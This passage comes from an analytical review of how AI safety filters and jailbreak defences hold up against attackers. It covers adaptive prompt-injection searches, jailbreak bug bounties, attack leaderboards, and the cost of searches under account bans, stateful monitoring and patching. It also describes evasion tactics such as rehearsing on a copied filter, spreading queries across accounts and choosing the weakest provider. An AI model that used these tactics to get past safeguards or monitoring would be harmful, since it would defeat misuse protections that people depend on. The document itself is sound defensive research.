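
### Filters that change over time

Shao and colleagues consider a decision-maker who judges one person after another and can change the filter each time. People don't see the current filter, but they know the earlier ones, as college applicants may know the cutoffs from previous years. They respond to a weighted average of these earlier filters, in which each filter counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one that followed it. People respond almost entirely to the most recent filter they know when $\gamma$ is close to 0, and give old and new filters almost equal weight when it is close to 1.

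The results count the decision-maker's mistakes in the worst case. Let $d$ be the number of mistakes that the best method would make if nobody adapted, $k_{\text{out}}$ the largest number of versions that anyone can choose from, and $k_{\text{in}}$ the largest number of different starting points that can lead to the same version. Up to constant factors, the bounds are:

- current filter public: $k_{\text{out}}\,d$
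- current filter hidden: at most $\dfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,k_{\text{in}}\,k_{\text{out}}\ln(k_{\text{in}}k_{\text{out}})\,d$

Hiding the filter can therefore multiply the bound by up to $k_{\text{in}}/(1-\gamma)$, ignoring the logarithm. If there are only a few candidate filters, a more conservative method can keep the number of mistakes roughly proportional to the number of candidates.

The bounds assume that some candidate filter would make no mistakes if everyone responded to it, that the decision-maker doesn't randomise, and that the correct verdict becomes known after each decision. Shao and colleagues show that each of the two factors is unavoidable in some cases, but leave open whether both can apply in full at once.

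The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from people's memory of old filters. Suppose a deserving applicant can submit either document L or document R. The decision-maker has accepted only L for a long time, then discovers that it should accept only R. After $n$ rounds under the new rule, applicants still give L a weight of $\gamma^n$, and they keep submitting it while that weight is above 1/2. The decision-maker therefore wrongly rejects seven deserving applicants in a row before applicants switch to R if $\gamma = 0.9$, and 69 if $\gamma = 0.99$.

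The factor $k_{\text{in}}$ comes from lost information. A deserving person who misjudges the filter may change their features and still get rejected. The decision-maker later learns that the person deserved to pass, but can't tell which of the $k_{\text{in}}$ possible starting points they came from, so the mistake may do little to improve the filter.

### When the people adapting are attackers

A bank loses a good customer when a creditworthy applicant misjudges its rule, but a mail provider gains when a spammer misjudges its filter. The price of opacity therefore does not carry over to attackers. If the families with 51 to 69 books were spammers, their one-book mistake would be a success for the defender.

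Secrecy can't help attackers get past a fixed filter if each makes one attempt and never accepts a cost greater than the value of passing. An attacker who guesses a passing message at an acceptable cost could, with full knowledge, send that message or a less costly one. The price of opacity is therefore zero or negative if only attackers adapt. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for filters with a single score, secrecy never lets through more undeserving people than publishing the filter does. They also prove that full disclosure leads to the fewest wrongful rejections. The argument about attackers also covers Dalvi and colleagues' corrected filter, which passes undisguised spam, because a sender who knew about the filter could send the same spam.

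The larger mistake bounds don't carry over either. In the example with two documents, the delay hurts the decision-maker because deserving people keep using the old document, whereas a spammer who keeps using last week's trick after the filter has changed gets caught. If harmless senders never change their messages, the defender learns from each mistake how that message should have been classified, regardless of what the attacker knew. As long as some candidate filter classifies every harmless message and every attack correctly, the worst case is $d$ mistakes whether the filter is secret or not.

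One of Ghalme and colleagues' findings still holds. A defender who hides the filter knows less about how attackers will respond, and so may choose the wrong filter. The table illustrates this risk with the earlier example of 100 attackers whose guesses about the threshold are off by up to 2 points. It lists the defender's loss from misses and false alarms.

| Value of passing | Threshold | Loss if attackers guess | Loss if attackers know |
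|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 4 | 30 | 110 |
| 1.8 | 3 | 40 | 40 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 50 | 110 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 60 | 140 |

If passing is worth 1.8, a defender who trusts in secrecy will choose a threshold of 4, which reduces the loss by 10 compared with a threshold of 3 if it stays secret. If it leaks, the defender loses 70 more than with a threshold of 3. Choosing 4 is therefore better on average only if the chance of a leak is below 1 in 8. The choice also fails without a leak if flagged attackers can try again. Those who changed too little the first time will lower the score further, so 60 of the 100 will get through and the loss will rise to 70. At a threshold of 3, trying again doesn't help attackers, because passing would leave them worse off.

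If passing is worth 2.5, a threshold of 4 is best whether or not attackers know it. Secrecy then reduces the loss from 110 to 50, and a leak only returns it to 110, the loss with a public filter. This suggests that the defender can reconcile the two starting positions by choosing the filter as if attackers knew it and treating any gain from secrecy as a bonus. That gain may be small against an attacker who can make many queries.

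### What secrecy costs honest users and outside testers

Secrecy affects most honest senders only when the filter flags them. A sender who knows the reason can often rephrase the message, while one who gets a bare refusal has to guess. This harm can be large enough to make publishing the filter the better choice. In the example with a value of 1.8, suppose half of the senders whose harmless messages get flagged would rephrase them successfully if they knew the rule. The defender's loss from publishing a threshold of 3 would then fall from 40 to 20, below the loss of 30 from a secret threshold of 4.

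Secrecy also favours people with better information. When applicants in the loan simulation saw few earlier decisions, the secret filter rejected roughly half of the qualified ones, even though they would have passed a public filter. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes related work in which people learn about a filter from their peers, so some groups know more than others. With content filters, attackers may well be the best-informed group, because they have much more reason to study the rule and share what they find than harmless users who are rarely flagged.

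Secrecy makes it hard for outside testers to tell a weak filter from a well-hidden one. At a threshold of 4, when passing is worth 1.8, testers who guess as the attackers do would get 20 of 100 messages through, while testers who knew the threshold would get all 100 through. The 20% figure is a fair estimate of the miss rate only while the threshold stays secret and attackers don't try again.

A provider can avoid much of this problem by sharing the filter confidentially with selected testers, or at least by giving them accounts that it won't ban, like those UK AISI had in its search. The public then has to rely on the provider's choice of testers and on what those testers are free to report. Researchers without such access lose as much as attackers do when they are detected, but gain much less from finding a message that passes.

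## What human and automated searches achieve against real filters

The theorems about queries don't cover neural networks, so researchers have to attack modern filters to learn how hard they are to evade. Since 2025, AI developers, a government institute and a research nonprofit have published large tests of this kind. Some attackers got through almost every time and others never did, partly because the tests differed in their filters, the information attackers had and what counted as success.

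### Automated search against published filters

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, often based on tests with only a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence they face, and got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

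Four of the twelve are filters against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something a language model will read, such as a calendar entry, to make the model act against its user. The planted text must both pass the filter and get the model to carry out the attacker's task. The automated search used a second language model to generate new versions of the text and built on the most promising ones, with up to 800 queries per scenario. It received the filter's score as well as its verdict after each query, so it was a score-based attack. An attacker who sees only verdicts would probably do worse.

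The table shows the results when the filters protected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed.

| Filter | Success of fixed attacks | Success of search | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
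| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but fewer than a third of the adaptive ones. It also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks completed, and Nasr and colleagues doubt it would keep its advantage at a tolerable false-alarm rate. PromptGuard interfered little with ordinary work but did little to stop the search. With GPT-5 Mini, which resists injections better on its own, the search succeeded 75% of the time both with PromptGuard and with no filter.

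Across the four filters and four language models, the median successful search took between 21 and 93 queries. Lowd and Meek's attack on much simpler spam filters took thousands, but it tried out words from a list and looked for a message that got through with close to the fewest possible word changes. The language-model searches could stop at any version that worked, and they drew on the model's knowledge of how people write. Most searches made little progress after 100 to 200 queries. Results varied a lot between runs, so starting again might have helped more than searching longer.

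Another of the twelve defences, MELON, runs the language model a second time with a hidden dummy task in place of the user's request. If the model takes the same actions in both runs, MELON attributes them to planted text. In tests with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, attacks succeeded in 100% of cases with no defence. Against MELON, a search run without knowledge of its design succeeded in 76% of cases and one that used this knowledge succeeded in 95%, so most of MELON's protection came from secrecy.

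### One search against hundreds of people

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. After each attempt, participants could see the model's reasoning and actions, but they didn't see a filter's scores or know whether there was a defence. The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one.

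This compares a single run of the search with the combined efforts of hundreds of people. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Even comparing individuals with the search is rough, because participants put more effort into some scenarios than others.

A group can succeed almost every time even if its members rarely do. If 400 people each independently have a 1% chance of solving a scenario, the chance that at least one of them does is 98%. The result would be almost the same if 20 of the 400 had a 20% chance each and the other 380 had none. So the group's success rate doesn't show how likely any single attacker is to succeed, or whether the successes came from luck spread over many people or from a few experts.

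More runs might also raise the search's 69% success rate. If its failures were due to chance, at least one of two independent runs would succeed in 90% of scenarios, and at least one of three in 97%. Extra runs would not help in any scenarios that the method cannot solve.

The share of individual submissions that succeeded is even harder to interpret. In one challenge, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a filter and 23.8% with PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions. The mix of participants may also have differed between the filtered and unfiltered versions.

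The collective figure matters most to a defender when attackers share what they find, because all of them can then use any one attacker's success. The individual results are a better guide when attackers work alone.

### Thousands of paid hours against Constitutional Classifiers

The longest human tests were of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. The participants tried to get a language model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the attack got the model to answer.

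Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports reached that level on more than six questions. No participant got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than six questions, even across all of their reports.

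The filter in this test would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The test shows that a very strict filter can resist attacks by many people for a long time, but no provider could use one that strict. Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. It reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 86% to under 5%, but the bounty participants never attacked it.

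In February 2025, Anthropic separately tested a later version in a public demonstration that anyone could join, and one participant found a universal jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues ran further bounties on four later systems, with eight questions. They counted an attack as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of the unprotected model's answers, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

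| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| First two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | none at full detail | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The final system had the fewest high-risk attacks per attempt, and an estimated 1,736 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. Unlike the 2025 result, this one applies to a filter that a provider could use in practice.

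However, the numbers of successful attacks are very small. If the final system had been as weak as the first one in the table, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none about 32% of the time. The chance of finding at most one high-risk attack would have been 12%. The results are therefore consistent with either a real improvement or luck.

The skill of the testers also matters. Participants in the bounty made 569,000 attempts on the first two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

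### Random and expert-guided combinations

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared several companies' safeguards by testing their models with attacks assembled from 67 known building blocks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A program combined the blocks at random to make 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 from blocks that tend to work. The attacks had to get past all of a provider's safeguards, including the model's own training to refuse, so the results don't show how well the filters work on their own.

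There were 72 forbidden requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Timm and colleagues called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
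| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Against Grok, about one random attack in 16 was universal, compared with three in four of the expert's. Against Gemini, it was one in 56, compared with almost one in two. Knowing which blocks tend to work therefore saved an attacker most of the search. But the expert and the random search mostly did best in the same places. Across the ten combinations of these two models and the five domains, the rank correlation between their success rates was 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. A random search can thus show a defender which domains need work, even though it understates how easily an expert would succeed.

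*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain, but the definition in the full report requires an attack to work in only one. The dollar figures assume that the attacker uses FAR.AI's tools.

The reported number of universal jailbreaks is probably too low, because the automated grader missed 24% of the successes that human graders found in a sample. If it missed that share for every attack, one that really worked on 95% of requests would appear to work on about 73%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. In biology the grader missed 33%, so even an attack that always worked could fall below 75%. The miss rate must have varied between attacks, since the grader found ten universal biology attacks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the finding that Grok 4.5 had none in biology is less reassuring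 than it seems.

The zeros for Claude and GPT-5.6 are also only limited evidence that these models are secure. If 0.3% of all possible combinations were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. More importantly, none of the 1,500 attacks changed in response to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left out searches that adapt in this way, like those Nasr and colleagues used, because running them on such a scale would have cost too much. They expect such searches to be particularly effective against the best-protected models. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI had also reported critical weaknesses in the safeguards of two earlier models from the same companies, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and it worked with the companies to address them.

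The earlier games each have only one defender, so they leave out a problem created by the differences between providers. Someone who doesn't care which model answers can go to the provider with the weakest safeguards. If Grok's answer is good enough, raising the cost of getting one from Claude from $14,000 to $28,000 makes no difference to that person.

### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

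The experts eventually succeeded against both systems, so the improvement is visible in the time to success but not in the success rate. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies attributes the improvement to engineering effort rather than to more intelligent models. In data from a public contest, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks.

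Total hours are also a poor measure of how thoroughly people have tested a filter, because many short searches don't necessarily get as far as one long one. The 183 active participants in the 2025 bounty spent an average of about 26 hours each. The four universal jailbreaks for the first of the later systems took an average of 27 hours to find. The systems were different, but many participants may have given up before they had spent as long as a successful search takes.

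Automation may reduce the need for expert time, as the UK institute's verdict-only search of 2026 suggests.

### How real searches differ from best responses

In most of the games, the attacker compares all possible messages and sends the best one. A person searching for a way past a real filter usually stops at the first message that works. Suppose two changes get a message past a filter. One preserves 90% of the message's value, but only a tenth of attackers find it first. The rest first find the other, which preserves 60%. In a best-response model, every attacker uses the 90% change, so the defender should block that one. If attackers stop at their first success, blocking it affects only a tenth of the attacks.

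Sharing makes the best-response model more realistic, because it lets all the attackers use the better change, including those who could never have found it themselves. The UK institute's 10-minute success depended on a weakness someone else had already made public, and most of FAR.AI's building blocks came from papers, code collections and online forums. Copying saves a lot of work but still takes some skill. Timm and colleagues usually had to adapt this material because they expected providers to have blocked the exact published versions.

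Skill also varies more than the logit and level-k models allow. Neither model describes the ability to invent a message nobody has tried before, which probably separated the experts from the other participants in these tests.

The tests also give a rough idea of how much attackers lose by changing a message, which the earlier models mostly had to assume. Cunningham and colleagues took the disguises from two attacks that got past the older classifiers and applied them to difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one of them and 32% with the other. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so the first disguise removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed most of it.

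Sharma and colleagues sent a sample of participants' messages from the 2025 bounty to a model with no safeguards, and the messages produced a sufficiently detailed answer only 16% of the time. They suggest that participants had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to disguise them. The rate was 14% with the model's ordinary safety training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. Most of the failed attempts would have failed without any filter, so counting them all as attacks that the filter stopped would exaggerate its effect.

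Different definitions of success can make the same filter look weak or strong. If an attack has a 60% chance of getting an answer to each of ten questions, and the chances are independent, it gets all ten answers only 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation, offered only as an illustration, to argue that partial answers are of little help with a long technical process. The calculation would overstate the filter's protection if an attacker could retry failed questions or find the missing steps elsewhere.

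### Whether paid testers resemble real attackers

The paid testers in the 2025 bounty had advantages that a real attacker would lack. Anthropic had selected them partly for their experience, and they knew how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could also submit an attack, learn which answers were detailed enough, and try again. Someone without scientific training who wanted to build a weapon would have no such feedback and might not notice that an answer was wrong.

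In other ways, a real attacker could be more dangerous. The bounty paid out $95,000, nearly $3,000 of it for answering surveys. The rest comes to about $20 per estimated hour, which is unlikely to keep the best experts working for long. Participants earned the money once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack. A state or a terrorist group might value success far more and keep trying for months.

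Testers also respond to what the organiser pays for. Sharma and colleagues found that in the most successful reports, testers had mainly exploited the grading, scoring well without getting much more usable information. This is a best response to the bounty's rules, but someone who needed the information itself would gain nothing from it.

The largest difference may be the penalty for detection. The programme let bounty participants continue after the filter had blocked them. In the test of the final system, they made about 114 attempts per estimated hour, or nearly two a minute, which suggests that some of them used automated tools. An attacker who loses an account after a few flagged messages would need a supply of new accounts to search this way.

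## Bans, monitoring and patches as moves in a repeated game

While an attacker replaces lost accounts, the provider can study the flagged messages and retrain the filter. The contest becomes a repeated game, in which the players choose many times and can base each choice on what has happened so far. Most of the earlier models give the defender a single move, but a real provider can also act between queries by closing accounts, linking related messages, or patching the filter against attacks that have worked.

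### What a search costs when accounts close

Suppose a search takes $N$ queries at a fee of $c$ each, the filter flags a share $f$ of them, and the provider closes an account after $k$ flags. If a new account costs $a$, the expected cost of the search is

$$C = N\left(c + \frac{f a}{k}\right).$$

A search of 100,000 queries, half of them flagged, produces 50,000 flags. If each account is banned after ten flags, the search uses up 5,000 accounts, which cost $10,000 at $2 each. A fee of one cent per query would add only $1,000. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 verdict-only search avoided the cost of lost accounts because its accounts were exempt from bans.

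In the terms of the earlier games, this provider has set a detection cost of 20 cents per flag. Dritsoula and colleagues took the detection cost as given, but a provider can raise it by closing accounts sooner. The drawback is that harmless users also get flagged. At the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on live traffic, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages can expect half a flag. If false alarms fell on users at random, the trade-off would be:

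| Flags before closure | Accounts the search uses | Cost of accounts | Harmless users who lose their account within 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | $100,000 | 39% |
| 3 | 16,667 | $33,333 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 5,000 | $10,000 | fewer than 1 in a billion |

In practice, false alarms cluster among certain users. A toxicologist with 2% of messages flagged would lose an account after about 500 messages, even if the ban rule allowed ten flags. Making accounts harder to get avoids this problem. If an identity check raised the attacker's price to $50 per account, the same search would cost $250,000, though every new user would have to go through the check.

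Attackers can respond by searching more cautiously. Suppose they could get the same result with 300,000 queries, of which only 5% were flagged. They would use up 1,500 accounts, which cost $3,000, so the slower search is cheaper as long as each query costs less than 3.5 cents.

The attacker may also have somewhere else to go. Let $V$ be the value of a success here and $s$ the chance that the search finds one. At another provider, an answer is worth $V'$ and costs $C'$ to get. Attacking here is a best response only if

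$$sV - C > \max(0,\; V' - C').$$

Suppose success is certain and worth $20,000, which would leave the attacker $10,000 after paying for accounts. A weaker model's answer is worth only $15,000, but getting it costs $58, FAR.AI's estimate for finding a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5. The attacker therefore chooses the weaker model and gains $14,942. The bans protect the first provider completely but reduce the attacker's gain by only about $5,000.

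A common minimum standard would make switching less attractive. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI has published one, a list of attacks that any frontier model should withstand. If all providers met it, $C'$ would rise for everyone.

### Rehearsing on a copy and sharing a find

The $10,000 figure holds only if the attacker sends every query to the real filter. An attacker with a copy of the filter, or a similar filter, can run the search privately and submit only the results to the real one. If each result has a one-in-ten chance of also passing the real filter, the attacker needs ten tries on average and collects nine flags, which cost less than one account. Getting the copy is then the main expense.

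Providers can also make copying harder. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that a defence called SEAT can force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to copy one model, which would cost $130 at $2 per account. The defence dates from 2021, and a modern safety classifier may be much harder to copy, but the example shows why making it expensive to search on the real filter may not protect it. The quality of the copy matters more, because if only one result in 10,000 carried over from the copy to the real filter, the attacker would collect about 10,000 flags and lose 1,000 accounts.

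Sharing also spreads the cost. A thousand people who split a $10,000 search pay $10 each, and anyone who copies the result from a public forum pays nothing for the search. However, the more people use an attack, the sooner the provider is likely to notice it. If each use is worth $50, the attackers need 200 uses before the provider patches the filter to recover the $10,000. Someone who wants a single, very valuable answer doesn't depend on later uses and has no reason to share.

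### Linking related queries

A cautious attacker may trigger few flags but usually still has to send many similar messages. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes detecting attacks from this pattern across a series of queries, instead of judging each query alone. The provider closes the account at each detection, so the attacker loses as many accounts as there are detections before the attack succeeds.

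A stateful detector stores a list of features for each query and measures how similar each new query is to the stored ones. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the provider rejects the query or bans the account. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* says that one such defence, Blacklight, has cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as zero.

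*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes a version of the detector that starts checking only after it has stored $k$ queries and clears its store after each detection, so an attack triggers at most one detection per $k+1$ queries. With $k = 49$, the cautious search of 300,000 queries would use up to 6,000 accounts and cost up to $12,000, instead of $3,000. At that maximum, it costs more than the faster search, which costs $10,000, so the attacker no longer gains by avoiding flags.

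Detecting attacks by comparing queries works only if the attacker's queries look alike and harmless ones don't. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of a security camera, whose successive pictures are nearly identical and may be mistaken for an attack. A business that sends a chatbot the same form letter with a different name each time could have the same problem. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that attackers can adjust the size and direction of their changes so that no two queries are similar enough to trigger detection. It proposes examining the whole query history instead of comparing queries in pairs.

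An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts, so that no single account shows a suspicious series. The provider could respond by comparing each query with those from all accounts, but this makes false matches much more likely. If two unrelated harmless queries look alike once in a million comparisons, a new query has a 0.1% chance of falsely matching something in a store of 1,000 queries from one account, and a 63% chance in a shared store of a million.

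Another approach, boundary detection, looks for accounts that send many queries close to the line between flagged and passing. Its weakness, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection*, is that an attacker who can place queries that close to the line has probably almost succeeded already.

Most of this research is about image classifiers, where an attacker typically makes thousands of tiny changes to one picture. A language model can reword every new version of a request, so a detector has to recognise the purpose the versions share. Providers do watch for patterns across messages. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) lists user monitoring among the measures that the industry body's members use or study, and Anthropic says it combines its classifiers with offline monitoring. Neither reports how often monitoring catches a search in progress, so the share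 of linked queries in the cost calculation is a guess for real providers.

### Patching after a few attacks

The query models assume the filter stays the same during the search. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studies a provider that lets some attacks through, notices them afterwards, and quickly retrains its filter to stop similar ones. The paper assumes the provider can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, for example with a check that is too slow or expensive to run on every answer in real time.

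Peng and colleagues tested this with six known kinds of attack on three language models, each protected by an input classifier. The provider saw one or more successful examples of each kind. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variations per kind, aimed at different forbidden requests, and the provider used these to update its defences. The researchers tested the updated defences on new attacks of the same kinds and on modified versions that the provider hadn't seen.

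Retraining the input classifier worked best. Retraining on a single example of each kind of attack cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% and that of modified versions by 93.6%. Blocking text patterns that a language model had derived from the examples also worked well on similar attacks, but much less well on modified ones.

Most of the benefit came from the variations. With only the observed examples, the retrained classifier let through 12% of attacks, averaged over original and modified versions. With 1,000 variations per kind of attack, it let through about 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the variations helped less consistently. The refusal rate on ordinary chatbot requests hardly rose, although Peng and colleagues note that this is partly because they retrained the classifier on requests from the same collection.

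The results partly answer a question Lowd and Meek left open about how much an attacker's knowledge is worth after the filter changes. In this test, an attacker who returned with a prepared modification succeeded about a sixteenth as often as before. That may be enough if retrying is cheap. Suppose a modified attack's success rate falls from 64% to 4%. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs 25 on average and is flagged 24 times. At 20 cents per flag, that costs $4.80, so the attack stays cheap after the patch unless each flag costs more.

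The modified attacks were also fixed in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the provider patches its filter might design attacks to evade the method, but they did not test this. An adaptive search against the patched classifier could do much better than the fixed attacks, as Nasr and colleagues found with other defences.

Patching also needs time and information. It works well against misuse that requires a long series of answers, or against an attacker who practises on minor requests before trying a dangerous one, because the provider can step in before much harm is done. If a single answer can do great damage, the patch comes too late. Outsiders can shorten the delay by reporting the jailbreaks they find, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that they need better ways to report them. Anthropic also allows for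 the possibility that some jailbreaks will exploit a basic capability of the model and take a long time to patch.

### A conversation as a Stackelberg game

A provider can also act within a single conversation. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models the conversation as a game whose state is everything both sides have written so far. The attacker writes an opening prompt, and the defender accepts it, rejects it or redirects it towards a safer answer. The attacker sees the reply and writes the next prompt. The attacker gets 1 and the defender −1 if the conversation ends in a jailbreak, and both get 0 if it ends safely or the defender blocks it.

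The solution works backwards from the end of the conversation. At each turn, the defender chooses the reply with the best final result, assuming the attacker responds as well as possible. Redirecting avoids a harmful answer now, but it can still be a mistake. If it gives the attacker material for a follow-up that the defender would accept, it is worth −1, whereas rejecting the first prompt would have been worth 0.

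Han and Zhu's payoffs leave out false alarms. A defender who rejects everything always gets 0, the best possible result, and so has no reason to answer anyone. Liu and colleagues' training game, by contrast, penalises refusals of harmless requests. Han and Zhu's attacker also loses nothing by being rejected, so their game does not model bans or the effort a search takes.

Nobody can work through every possible conversation, so Han and Zhu define a local version of equilibrium. Let $v(h)$ be 1 if conversation $h$ has produced a jailbreak and 0 if it hasn't, and let $\bar v(h)$ be the average success rate of similar prompts that the attacker could try instead. A conversation without a jailbreak is in local $\varepsilon$-equilibrium if

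$$\bar v(h) \leq v(h) + \varepsilon,$$

which means that the average is at most $\varepsilon$. They call a conversation fragile if the current prompt fails but many similar ones would work.

This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because it uses an average. If 2% of the alternatives succeed, the condition still holds for $\varepsilon = 0.02$. An attacker who tries 100 of them at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works. If there is no penalty for failed attempts, this attacker has an incentive to keep trying.

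Han and Zhu's defence, the Purple Agent, simulates an attacker's search to find dangerous prompts before a real attacker does. It stores every prompt that has led to a real or simulated jailbreak and blocks new prompts that are very similar in meaning to any of them. Han and Zhu tested it on four language models against two automated searches, one of which concentrated on the most promising lines of attack. The table shows the average number of successful jailbreaks in 100 queries over five runs.

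| Model | Basic search: undefended | Basic search: defended | Guided search: undefended | Guided search: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.8 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.2 | 19.4 | 33.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 29.4 | 7.4 | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 26.2 | 14.2 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

The defence reduced jailbreaks in every case, but by as little as a fifth for the guided search against Llama. Even in the best result, attackers succeeded seven times in 100 queries, and many attackers need only one success. Han and Zhu describe the defence as precise because it blocked few prompts, but the test included no harmless users, so they could not count false alarms.

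The evidence for a local equilibrium is a two-dimensional plot of the successful prompts. They form dense clusters without the defence but are few and scattered with it, which Han and Zhu interpret as a sign that similar prompts no longer work. But the defence blocks anything close to an earlier success, so successes would be scattered whether or not other dangerous prompts remained just outside the blocked areas. Testing the claim would require sampling prompts around each safe conversation and measuring how many succeed, which is the quantity $\bar v$ in the definition.

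The results for longer searches also count against the claim. If the defence were closing off the dangerous areas, successes should become rarer as its memory grows. But with the guided search on DeepSeek-V3, the success rate rose from 10% in runs of 50 queries to 18% in runs of 100 and 20% in runs of 200. With the basic search, it fell from 8% to 7%. The test therefore supports the Purple Agent as a partial defence, but it doesn't show that the game reached an equilibrium.

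### Whether every set of guardrails can be defeated

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), a scientist at NIST, claims to prove that some attack always remains against every provider. If so, a provider can at best make that attack hard to find. The paper, which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

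The proof uses a version of the theorem about computer programs. For any number $n$, only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. If prompts can have any length, infinitely many are forbidden, so the statement "every program that prints prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

A program could go through all of these prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first prompt for which a checker accepts a proof of the statement. The program would have to contain the number $n$, but if $n$ is a million, that takes only 20 bits. With another 10,000 bits of code, the whole program would be 10,020 bits long. If it ever printed a prompt, it would be a short program printing something that only long programs can print. It therefore never finishes, so a checker that accepts only valid proofs can't verify the statement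 for any prompt, even though the statement is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The unprovable statement is about how long a program has to be, and a filter can flag a prompt without determining that length. The proof even takes its prompts from the set that the policy blocks. A filter that flags everything is a counterexample, because it is a finite rule that no prompt can evade. Such a filter is useless, but the theorem doesn't account for usefulness or false alarms, so it can't exclude this filter or distinguish it from the ones providers use.

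A second theorem covers real models, which limit the length of a prompt. It uses the same statement about program length and has the same gap. Vassilev also argues, correctly, that even with a length limit there are far too many possible prompts to test them all, so a provider can't establish by exhaustive testing that its filter is secure. Experience supports the practical claim better than the theorems do, since the UK AI Security Institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

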